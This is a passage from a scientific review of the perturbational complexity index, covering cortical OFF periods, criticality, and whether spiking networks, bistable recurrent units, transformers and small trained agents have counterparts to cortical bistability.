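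The index can't in general be detecting the absence of OFF periods, because several of these causes of low complexity don't require an OFF period. A local silence also need not end the effects of a pulse. In awake patients, contacts beside the stimulated site fell silent but stayed phase-locked for about half a second.

Reproducible effects are necessary for a high score but not sufficient. In slices of visual cortex, kainate doubled the duration of phase-locking but hardly changed the score. A highly synchronized response can also be simple despite very consistent timing.

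Excitability is also a poor match for what the index detects. Besides the kainate result, Destexhe and colleagues describe recordings from people with temporal lobe epilepsy. In one, an experimenter stimulated the amygdala once a second while recording from the hippocampus. The responses grew until a seizure began after about 24 seconds, and then the hippocampus no longer responded to the pulses. A simple model reproduced this sequence. With a background input of 60 spikes per second, a pulse evoked a moderate response. The response was largest at 110, and at 120 the model produced a seizure-like rhythm that the same pulse did not change.

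A small increase in drive can turn a very responsive network into an unresponsive one. The experiments behind this claim did not measure PCI, and later work suggests that seizures in the neocortex may not follow the same course. But Sarasso and colleagues' review includes evidence that brain complexity falls during seizures with loss of consciousness, even though brain metabolism rises.

Excitability is also hard to treat as a single quantity, because a cortex can be more excitable for one input and less excitable for another. In the auditory cortex of rats, weak inputs evoked larger responses during up states than during down states, while strong inputs evoked smaller ones.

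How far a response spreads is also a poor guide to the depth of anesthesia. In mouse experiments by Montagni and colleagues, which Destexhe and colleagues also review, a puff of air to the whiskers evoked a brief, local response during wakefulness. The response was widespread and sustained under light isoflurane, then more local again under deeper anesthesia.

Activity must differ between areas for the index to be high, but variety alone is not enough, because averaging removes random, unrelated activity. The index is therefore best described as detecting whether one pulse affects many areas, at consistent times and in different ways. OFF periods can disrupt all three conditions at once by ending activity early, making areas behave alike and scattering when they restart.

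### Is the waking cortex near a critical point?

Criticality might explain why some networks can produce this combination. If each burst of activity triggers m further bursts on average, and m is less than 1, the expected total, including the first burst, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m). The total is 2 bursts if m is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If m is above 1, activity grows until it involves the whole network.

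A subcritical network with m well below 1 should therefore give a small, brief response, and a supercritical network (m above 1) should give a large but uniform one. Both responses would have low scores, like the local and global responses in sleep. Near m = 1, responses vary widely in size and duration.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Maschke and colleagues cite work by Shew and colleagues, who used drugs to increase excitation or inhibition in cultures of cortical cells. Stimulation evoked the most varied patterns at an intermediate balance between the two, where spontaneous activity also looked critical.

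Maschke and colleagues looked for the same relationship in people, using recordings from the earlier comparison of propofol, xenon and ketamine in 15 healthy adults, five for each drug. They analyzed a few minutes of resting EEG from before the magnetic pulses. They marked voltage swings more than 2 standard deviations from the mean and grouped swings less than about 8 milliseconds apart into "avalanches". Under propofol and xenon, avalanches were fewer and smaller, and each swing was followed by fewer others. Ketamine shortened avalanches but left most of the other measures close to their waking values.

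The researchers had expected xenon to make the brain supercritical, because a pulse under xenon evokes a wave across the whole cortex, but the measures moved in the subcritical direction. They suggest that xenon may induce bistability, which would explain the large wave. The criticality account of xenon therefore depends on bistability, though it could have been an alternative to it.

Maschke and colleagues also tested for chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow over time. Waking activity seemed to lie slightly on the chaotic side of the boundary, and propofol and xenon moved it further into chaos. The anesthetized brain was therefore too disordered by this test, although it was too damped by the other. They treat these as separate kinds of criticality, so "nearness to a critical point" refers to at least two properties here.

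### Predicting PCI without a pulse

Maschke and colleagues then used 16 features of the resting EEG to predict each person's highest PCI. They trained the model on 14 people and tested it on the fifteenth, repeating this for each person. The predictions differed from the true scores by 0.065 on average. A cutoff of 0.35 perfectly separated wakefulness and ketamine from propofol and xenon with both the true and the predicted scores.

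This is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores fall into two well-separated groups. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* gives standard deviations of 0.05 for waking scores, 0.04 under propofol and 0.06 under xenon. The average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is about 0.8 standard deviations, so if the 15 people varied by similar amounts, a model that only distinguished the conditions and predicted each one's average score would be off by about 0.04. Maschke and colleagues' errors were 0.04–0.06 when they made predictions within one condition at a time, so there is little sign that criticality explains differences between individuals.

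The features may also have predicted PCI because they detected slow waves. They included general measures such as the steepness of the EEG spectrum, and Maschke and colleagues acknowledge that their avalanche method mainly picks up slow activity. If OFF periods produced both the slow waves and the simple response to a pulse, the two would be correlated even if criticality played no role. But *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* reports high PCI scores in many minimally conscious patients whose resting EEG was very slow. Maschke and colleagues say it is too early to apply their method to patients with damaged brains.

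Criticality is also hard to recognize. Near a critical point, avalanche sizes should follow a power law, in which each doubling of size makes avalanches rarer by the same factor. *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* points out that systems that are not critical can also produce power laws. In the 15 people, avalanche sizes followed a power law with a cutoff in 25 of 30 recordings, and the five exceptions all came from wakefulness. The shape of the distribution alone therefore can't identify the waking state. A stricter test checks whether the slopes for avalanche size and duration have the mathematical relationship expected at a critical point. Deviation from this relationship grew under propofol and xenon, but not significantly under ketamine.

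Ketamine matters most here because people can be unresponsive under it and still have a high PCI. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* concludes that all the human anesthesia studies it covers, including those with ketamine, point to a departure from criticality. The measure affected by ketamine was the pair correlation function, which describes how much synchrony between areas fluctuates. Maschke and colleagues found no significant change in this measure under any of the three drugs they tested, possibly because they calculated it from scalp channels, while earlier studies used estimated cortical sources. Whether criticality follows PCI or only responsiveness therefore still depends on the measure.

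### High complexity at intermediate coupling

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) simulated a brain of 84 regions with connections of varying strength. Each region can switch between two stable states, one with high firing and one with low firing, in response to noise or input from other regions. The regions acted almost independently when connections were weak, and most stayed in the high-firing state when connections were strong. At intermediate strengths, a pulse could increase the complexity of activity as much as fivefold. Spontaneous activity was also most "fluid" near these strengths, meaning that the pattern of correlations between regions changed most over time.

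The model's regions don't fatigue as they fire, yet their responses lost complexity at both extremes, so a network can respond simply without fatigue-driven silence. The result also shows that a network with two stable states, in the mathematical sense, can produce complex responses.

The height of the peak is less certain. Breyton and colleagues ran 140 trials for each of 17 stimulated regions near the best setting, but only six per region at other settings. They kept the highest value at each setting, and the highest of 2,380 values will usually exceed the highest of 102 even if nothing else differs. Their score also covered ten seconds of activity and did not average over trials, so it doesn't test reproducibility as PCI does.

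In human EEG, fluidity perfectly separated propofol and xenon from wakefulness and ketamine. But the EEG came from the same 15 people that Maschke and colleagues studied, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

In Cattani and colleagues' model, most pulses silenced the wake-like network when it was close to the boundary with slow oscillations. This suggests that being near a boundary can make a network more likely to fall silent. A theory that explains complex responses by criticality therefore has to specify which boundary matters and how close the cortex should be to it.

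For now, criticality seems more useful as a possible description of the whole network than as an alternative explanation to OFF periods. Stronger adaptation could both move a network away from a critical point and make it fall silent after a pulse. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the distance from criticality while keeping the silence the same, but the human studies only compared existing states.

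### Reasoning from a score to its cause

A low score alone doesn't show that an OFF period occurred. Researchers also need to see a strong first response, which rules out destroyed tissue, followed by a drop in high-frequency power. An early end to phase-locking would suggest that later activity was no longer timed to the stimulus. Recordings from several sites can show whether the response was local or uniform.

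Even this evidence wouldn't prove that the silence lowered the score, because some stroke patients and rats under ketamine had clear suppression without very low scores. The drug experiments in slices remain the best evidence for a causal role.

A high score shows that the pulse had lasting, varied and reproducible effects. It is evidence against a widespread silence that ended those effects early, but it doesn't rule out a local silence or one after which the cortex restarted on time.

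Inferring consciousness from a high score requires a further premise, that such effects reliably accompany experience. The evidence for this premise comes mostly from people who can report their experiences. Sarasso and colleagues count consciousness as present if a person reports an experience, either immediately or after waking, or shows minimal but reliable behavioral signs, and as absent otherwise. Their review identified 182 studies of complexity measures, and every study that compared the two conditions found higher complexity when consciousness was present. This strongly supports a correlation, though an experience without such a report or sign would count as unconsciousness under this definition.

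Slow waves are a less reliable guide. Sarasso and colleagues list conscious people with large, persistent slow waves, including some who had taken the drugs atropine or tiagabine and some children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. This favors using the response to a pulse over the resting EEG, but the premise is still needed.

Nilsen and colleagues suggest that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness more than the content of a particular experience. PCI stays roughly constant during wakefulness, whereas the diversity of spontaneous activity falls when people close their eyes and rises under psychedelics. On this view, a high score in an unresponsive patient indicates that the brain could support experience, but gives little information about what the patient is experiencing.

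The premise also has to specify which systems it covers. A higher score in a drug-treated slice of ferret cortex is not a sign of consciousness, and the link between the 0.31 cutoff and experience is based on reports from people with whole brains.

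## Whether artificial networks have a counterpart to cortical bistability

Calculating the perturbational complexity index (PCI) requires only a disturbance and a record of what follows, so it could also be done for an artificial network. Interpreting the score would depend partly on whether the network can enter something like the OFF periods of a sleeping cortex.

A counterpart to cortical bistability would need three things:

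1. Fatigue. Activity builds up something that later pushes the same units' activity down.
2. Shared silence. Many units stop at about the same time, leaving too few to carry on the effects of an input.
3. A restart that has lost its timing. Activity resumes, but the moment when it resumes no longer depends on the input.

Cattani and colleagues attribute all three to the sleeping cortex, where they say firing resumes "in a stochastic manner" after an OFF period. Their simulation also has all three when adaptation is strong, so a computer program can have this property. But they built the simulation to imitate the cortex. The table compares the simulation with other kinds of network, most of which are built to perform tasks.

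| Network | Fatigue | Shared silence | Restart unrelated to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattani and colleagues' model with strong adaptation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spiking models with sleep-like slow oscillations | Probably | Yes | Plausible |
| Trained spiking networks with adapting neurons | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Recurrent units with two stable states | No | No | No |
| Transformers | No | No | No |

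### Spiking networks with sleep-like oscillations

Units in most artificial networks pass continuous numbers to one another, but units in spiking networks send brief pulses, as neurons do. A group including Capone, Golosio and Paolucci trained spiking models of the thalamus and cortex to recognize images, then made them oscillate as the cortex does in deep sleep.

In *Sleep-like slow oscillations improve visual classification through synaptic homeostasis and memory association* (2018), the model first learned a set of handwritten digits. During the slow oscillation, its synapses could still change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which typically strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. When a learned pattern became active again during an up state, signals from the cortex to the thalamus and back also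 activated neurons that coded for similar images. The plasticity rule then strengthened the links between these groups, so different examples of the same digit became associated. After this "sleep", the model retrieved and classified digits better.

*Thalamo-cortical spiking model of incremental learning combining perception, context and NREM-sleep-mediated noise-resilience* (2020) extends the approach to learning in noisy conditions. Noise during training can leave some memories with stronger synapses than others, giving them an unfair advantage when groups of neurons compete to identify an image. Slow oscillations evened out the synaptic weights and improved classification.

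These models are the closest match to the cortex among networks that learn a task. Their neurons fall silent together as part of a slow oscillation. Fatigue usually drives the oscillation in such simulations, as in the model by Compte and colleagues, and random input could make the restart irregular. But the models were meant to reproduce brain recordings, so they should be expected to resemble the brain. The results also concern learning, and the benefit seems to come from the patterns replayed during the up states. The results don't show what the silence contributes, or how long a pulse would affect the network during the oscillation.

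### Fatigue that lengthens memory

Adaptation can also have nearly the opposite effect. In *Long short-term memory and learning-to-learn in networks of spiking neurons* (2018), Bellec and colleagues trained recurrent spiking networks in which some neurons adapted. Each spike raised the neuron's firing threshold, which then slowly fell back. This meets the first requirement, because a neuron that has just been active is harder to activate again.

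The raised thresholds served as a memory of which neurons had fired recently, and training adjusted the connections so that the network could use it. This memory could outlast the firing because the thresholds changed slowly. If fatigue decays with a time constant of 1 second, for example, 74% of it remains after 300 milliseconds, far more than in Cattani and colleagues' model. On tasks that require memory, the adapting networks performed almost as well as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which were then a standard choice for such tasks.

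In 2020, Bellec and colleagues built on this result by training similar networks with a learning rule that doesn't require storing the network's whole history. In 2021, Salaj and colleagues also built on it, examining how adaptation helps networks use information spread out over time. They found that networks can store an item as a negative imprint, in which the neurons that responded most strongly to the item respond less afterwards.

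Whether fatigue preserves or destroys information about an input seems to depend on how evenly the fatigue is spread across neurons. In the simulated cortex, a pulse tires all the excitatory neurons together, whereas in a trained network, different inputs tire different neurons and the rest stay active. In the real cortex, too, if neurons enter an OFF period with different amounts of fatigue, they could carry some trace of the input through the silence, provided the fatigue doesn't decay first.

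### Units with two stable states

Recurrent networks feed the output of their units back in as input at the next step, which lets them retain information over time. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2021), Vecoven, Ernst and Drion designed a unit that can be bistable in the mathematical sense. A simplified version follows this rule:

h(new) = tanh(a · h(old) + x)

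Here h is the unit's activity, x is its input, and a is the strength of its feedback onto itself. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the full design, a varies between 0 and 2 depending on the input and the unit's current activity, so the network can learn when to make a unit bistable.

Without input, the activity stays the same only if h = tanh(a · h). When a is 1 or less, the only solution is 0. When a is 2, the solutions are 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96.

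The rule multiplies a small deviation from any of these values by the slope of the curve at that point, 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so the deviation doubles at each step and the unit moves away, which makes 0 unstable. At +0.96 and −0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so the deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step and the unit returns, which makes both values stable.

Suppose the unit rests at −0.96 and receives an input of 3 for a single step. Its activity jumps to about 0.8, then rises to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, where it stays after the input has gone. A weaker input of 1 raises the activity only to −0.72, and the unit soon returns to −0.96. The unit therefore retains a record of any single-step input above about 1.92 until something switches it back.

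A pulse to a sleeping cortex soon stops affecting the timing of activity. A network of units with two stable states, by contrast, could keep a record of the pulse indefinitely. Its PCI might still be low, because a unit that stays switched on produces the same entry in every later column of the matrix from which PCI is computed.

Adding a fatigue variable would make the unit more like a cortical neuron. Suppose fatigue, f, closes a tenth of its distance to 1 at each step while h is positive, and loses a tenth of its value at each step while h is negative. Subtract it from the input:

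h(new) = tanh(2 · h(old) − f + x)

The high state now exists only while f is below about 0.53. (It disappears where the slope equals 1, at h = 0.71, which gives f = 1.41 − 0.88.) If a pulse puts the unit in the high state, f passes this limit at the eighth step. The activity then falls and becomes negative at about the fifteenth step, so the unit no longer stores the pulse permanently.

The unit doesn't restart either, because its low state remains stable once the fatigue has worn off. With stronger fatigue and a constant input, the unit can alternate between high and low activity by itself. But if it starts from the same condition and receives the same pulse, it will restart at the same step every time. For the restart time to vary between trials, the unit would also need random input or a varying starting condition. For many such units to fall silent together, they would have to excite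 one another strongly enough.

### One pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream passes through a series of layers, or blocks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the calculation for one block:

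h(after) = h(before) + F(Norm(h(before)))

Norm rescales the stream to a standard size. F is the block's calculation, and the block adds the result to the stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that a block contains attention heads, which can read the streams of the current and earlier tokens, and a small network that works only on the current token. One run through all the blocks, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token.

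In this calculation, no quantity builds up with a unit's activity and later suppresses that unit. Each unit computes its output once per token, so within a forward pass it has no later activity to suppress. The same units run again with the same weights for the next token, and the network carries over only its stored results for earlier tokens, which the attention heads can read.

Training can produce something that looks like fatigue for particular words. Researchers have found attention heads that perform "copy suppression", lowering the probability of a word when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. This is a learned response to specific content, and the rest of the network stays active.

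The frequency penalty that many text-generation programs offer is a closer match to fatigue, though it operates outside the network. It lowers a token's score in proportion to how often that token has already appeared. The penalty grows with use, but it applies to tokens instead of the network's units and usually doesn't wear off. It also can't silence the model, because the program still has to choose a token.

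Because the equation adds each block's output to the residual stream, shared silence is also unlikely to stop a disturbance. If a block added zero, any disturbance already in the stream would pass through unchanged, whereas a silent area of cortex passes on no spikes. A later block can remove the disturbance only by adding its opposite.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes blocks near the beginning of several language models that add extreme values to a few channels of the residual stream. These values persist until blocks near the end cancel them. The sequence slightly resembles a burst of firing followed by silence, but it ends at a fixed depth in the network, no matter how much activity came before, and the other channels remain active. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, a channel can grow very large without much effect on the next block, because normalization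 removes most of the information about size.

A forward pass contains no random restart. The same text and weights give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences that can arise when the hardware groups the calculations differently. Most variation between runs comes from sampling, in which the program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. That token becomes part of the context for the next pass, so two runs can soon diverge. If the program always picks the most probable token, or uses the same random numbers each time, repeated runs match except for occasional rounding effects.

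An experimenter can therefore run the same text through a network with and without a disturbance and subtract one result from the other, which is impossible in a brain. Within a forward pass, the effect of the disturbance can become small, but it can't disappear into random variation in timing the way the brain's fast activity does after an OFF period.

Some newer language models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token. This state could act as fatigue, but only if the designers or training made it suppress recently active units. The restart after an OFF period would still need a source of randomness.

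### Disturbances that later layers absorb

A disturbance can fade in a transformer without an OFF period. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to a language model's residual stream and compared the disturbed stream with the normal one. Over the following layers, the two streams pointed in increasingly similar directions, and the part of their difference that lay along the added vector shrank exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens disturbances.

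Both measures can miss lasting effects. The residual stream often grows as it passes through the layers, so a difference of constant size would change its direction less and less. Measuring along the added vector avoids this problem but misses any effect that later layers have moved into other directions, as one would expect if they used the added information. The results show that the original disturbance fades, but some of its effects may persist.

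*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers moved the residual stream to a different position at various layers and followed its path from there. The stream tended to return toward its average path, most reliably when it was moved in the middle layers. The researchers compare this to an attractor, a state to which a system returns from many starting points.

Some disturbances persist, though. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually changed the residual stream after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changed within "stable regions" but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Networks with random weights had no such regions. The regions appeared during training, and their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.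 A disturbance of a given size can therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how close the stream is to a boundary.

Language models can also compensate for damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the term self-repair for later components making up for earlier ones that researchers have removed. In one well-studied example, researchers disable the attention heads that supply the name needed to complete a sentence, and backup heads take over. Part of the effect comes from normalization, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream.

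*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that part of self-repair comes from opposition already present in the undamaged model. Some components push against the main prediction, and that push changes when researchers remove what it was balancing. Self-repair might look like a reaction to reduced activity, somewhat as fatigue is a reaction to increased activity, but on this account the opposition doesn't have to build up first.

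Absorption in a transformer therefore meets none of the three requirements. It shares only degeneracy with what Pigorini and colleagues described in sleep. Different starting points lead to similar outcomes, but there is no indeterminism from a random restart. Absorption may also be useful, because a network that ignores small irrelevant changes can give more reliable answers.

### Repetitive text

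Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. The output is then simple and stereotyped, like a slow wave, and a small change to the context may not stop it. But each repetition adds another example to the context, which can make the next repetition more likely, whereas fatigue would tend to end the loop.

The units also remain active throughout the loop, so there is no silence. Sampling an unlikely token could end the loop at an unpredictable moment, which is the closest text generation comes to a random restart. But the network would be escaping continuous activity rather than silence, which is more like noise switching a system between two stable states.

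In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) recorded 128 channels of activity in GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019, while it generated 256 tokens. They ran 15 trials for each of five conditions. Their index combined two measures used in brain research: how long fluctuations stay correlated over time, and how much the synchrony between channels varies. It averaged 0.41 when the prompts asked for reasoning, −0.19 when sampling was very random, and −0.58 when the prompts asked for repetition, the lowest of the five conditions.

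This ordering fits the idea that repetition is a low-complexity state, but the evidence is weak. The difference between reasoning and repetition was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The published means and standard errors also imply a t value of about 8 for this comparison, but the paper reports 2.48. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so a request to repeat a word may not always have produced repetition. Ugail and Howard applied no pulse, so their index describes ongoing activity and can't show whether the effects of a disturbance end early. They also state that the index doesn't measure consciousness.

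### A complexity score for trained agents

Researchers often calculate PCI for simulations of the brain. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025), for example, applies the method of Casali and colleagues to a simulated whole brain. But as of late 2026, there appears to be only one PCI measurement in a network trained to perform a task, and none in a language model.

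That measurement comes from *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025), which describes small agents that learned to navigate a grid and report cues by imitating a program that already knew the correct actions. One agent was feedforward and had no memory. Another had a recurrent layer of 64 units. A third added a "workspace" of four memory slots, whose contents it broadcast to the part that chose its actions. This design follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain.

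Phua injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded its later states, converted them to ones and zeros and compressed the result. Averaged over 20 separately trained agents of each kind, the workspace agent scored lowest, at 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the recurrent agent and 0.84 for the feedforward one. The workspace agent should have scored highest if complexity reflected how tightly the parts of an agent are coupled.

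The feedforward agent's score shows that this measure differs from PCI in people. An agent without memory can carry a disturbance from one step to the next only by taking a different action and then seeing something different. Its high score therefore probably reflects changes in its surroundings or other ongoing activity. Phua's description of the method leaves out the averaging over trials and the baseline test, which would remove most of these effects from the human index. Phua also doesn't specify what the pulse disturbed in the two agents that had no workspace.

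Phua reports no silence in the workspace agent. One explanation Phua offers for the agent's low score is that disturbances decay back toward a small set of organized patterns, which would mean the pulse's effect is lost early, but Phua didn't measure this decay. Another possible explanation Phua gives is that the shared workspace makes different parts of the activity redundant.

Persistence might also explain the score. The agent wrote to its slots only occasionally, and they rarely filled up during a 32-step episode. A slot whose contents stay the same for many steps is easy to compress. If the pulse changed a slot, the score could be low because the change lasted, much as with the unit that has two stable states.

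A separate test also makes it doubtful that the workspace agent absorbed disturbances. Noise only 4% as large as the normal signal in the slots reduced its accuracy from 100% to 75%. This shows that small disturbances could affect the agent's decisions, but not how long the effect of a single pulse lasted.

### What the index would measure without silence

PCI may lose its meaning in a network that can't fall silent as the cortex does. In people, researchers can check a low score against high-frequency suppression, the loss of phase-locking and reports of experience. A low score from a transformer would have none of this support. Phua's result favors this view, since the agents ranked in the reverse of the order expected from the theory behind the index.

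The opposing view is that PCI measures how varied a response is, whatever limits that variety. *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes the index as quantifying the diversity of the EEG response to a pulse, a definition that doesn't depend on OFF periods. Low scores have several causes even in the cortex, so an artificial network's lack of OFF periods doesn't make the measurement meaningless.

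Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, takes an approach close to the second view and proposes measures that apply to both brains and artificial networks. They start from the Jacobian, a table that lists how much each output would change after a small change to each input. "Transparency" is roughly the number of independent differences that get through:

ρ = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

The singular values σ measure how strongly the system transmits each independent pattern of change. "Integrity" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard it is to split the system into separate parts. Balduzzi multiplies the two to get the "integral rank".

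An example with four areas shows how integral rank relates to the responses seen in sleep. If each area responds only to its own stimulation, transparency is 4 but integrity is 0, so the integral rank is 0. If every area responds identically to stimulation anywhere, integrity and transparency are both 1, so the integral rank is 1. The integral rank reaches its maximum of 4 if each area affects all the others equally strongly but in a different pattern of increases and decreases. Like PCI, integral rank is low for both purely local and uniform global responses, and its calculation doesn't take into account what caused them.

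But the integral rank might not reflect an early loss of the pulse's effect, which matters for cortical bistability. If all the effects of a disturbance shrink by the same factor, the score stays the same, even when they become almost too small to detect. Balduzzi notes that fading can lower the score only if it is selective or the model includes noise.

Balduzzi also proposes that this structure shapes experience, a much stronger claim than saying that the measure describes a response. The proposal conflicts with integrated information theory, which assigns zero integrated information to any purely feedforward network. A single forward pass could therefore have a varied response and a positive integral rank but no integrated information. A high PCI wouldn't show which theory is right.

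PCI is hard to apply to a transformer because its definition relies on features of brain recordings that a transformer lacks. In a brain, random variation before the pulse sets the threshold for a significant response. In an exact comparison between two runs of a transformer, almost every number downstream of the disturbance may differ slightly. If every difference counted, nearly all the entries in the matrix would be ones, and the source entropy would be too close to zero for the normalization to be reliable.

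An experimenter could set a minimum size for a response, or use many prompts as trials and keep only the effects that were consistent across them. The experimenter would also have to decide whether the columns of the matrix represent layers or tokens. These choices could produce quite different scores for the same network, and there is no group of transformers with known experiences to check them against.

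A complexity score could help compare artificial networks if the pulse and the response were clearly defined. It couldn't show that a network had gone through something like an OFF period, and the 0.31 cutoff wouldn't apply. Destexhe and colleagues similarly consider versions of PCI adapted to other biological systems useful for studying dynamics but not for inferring consciousness directly.

The spiking models that learn digits would be better suited to testing for the failure seen in cortex. Researchers could keep a trained model's connections fixed, give it the same pulse under weak and strong adaptation, and measure silence, phase-locking and PCI together. They could also present a digit just before the silence and test whether the network could still identify it afterwards, which would show directly whether the silence had erased the input.
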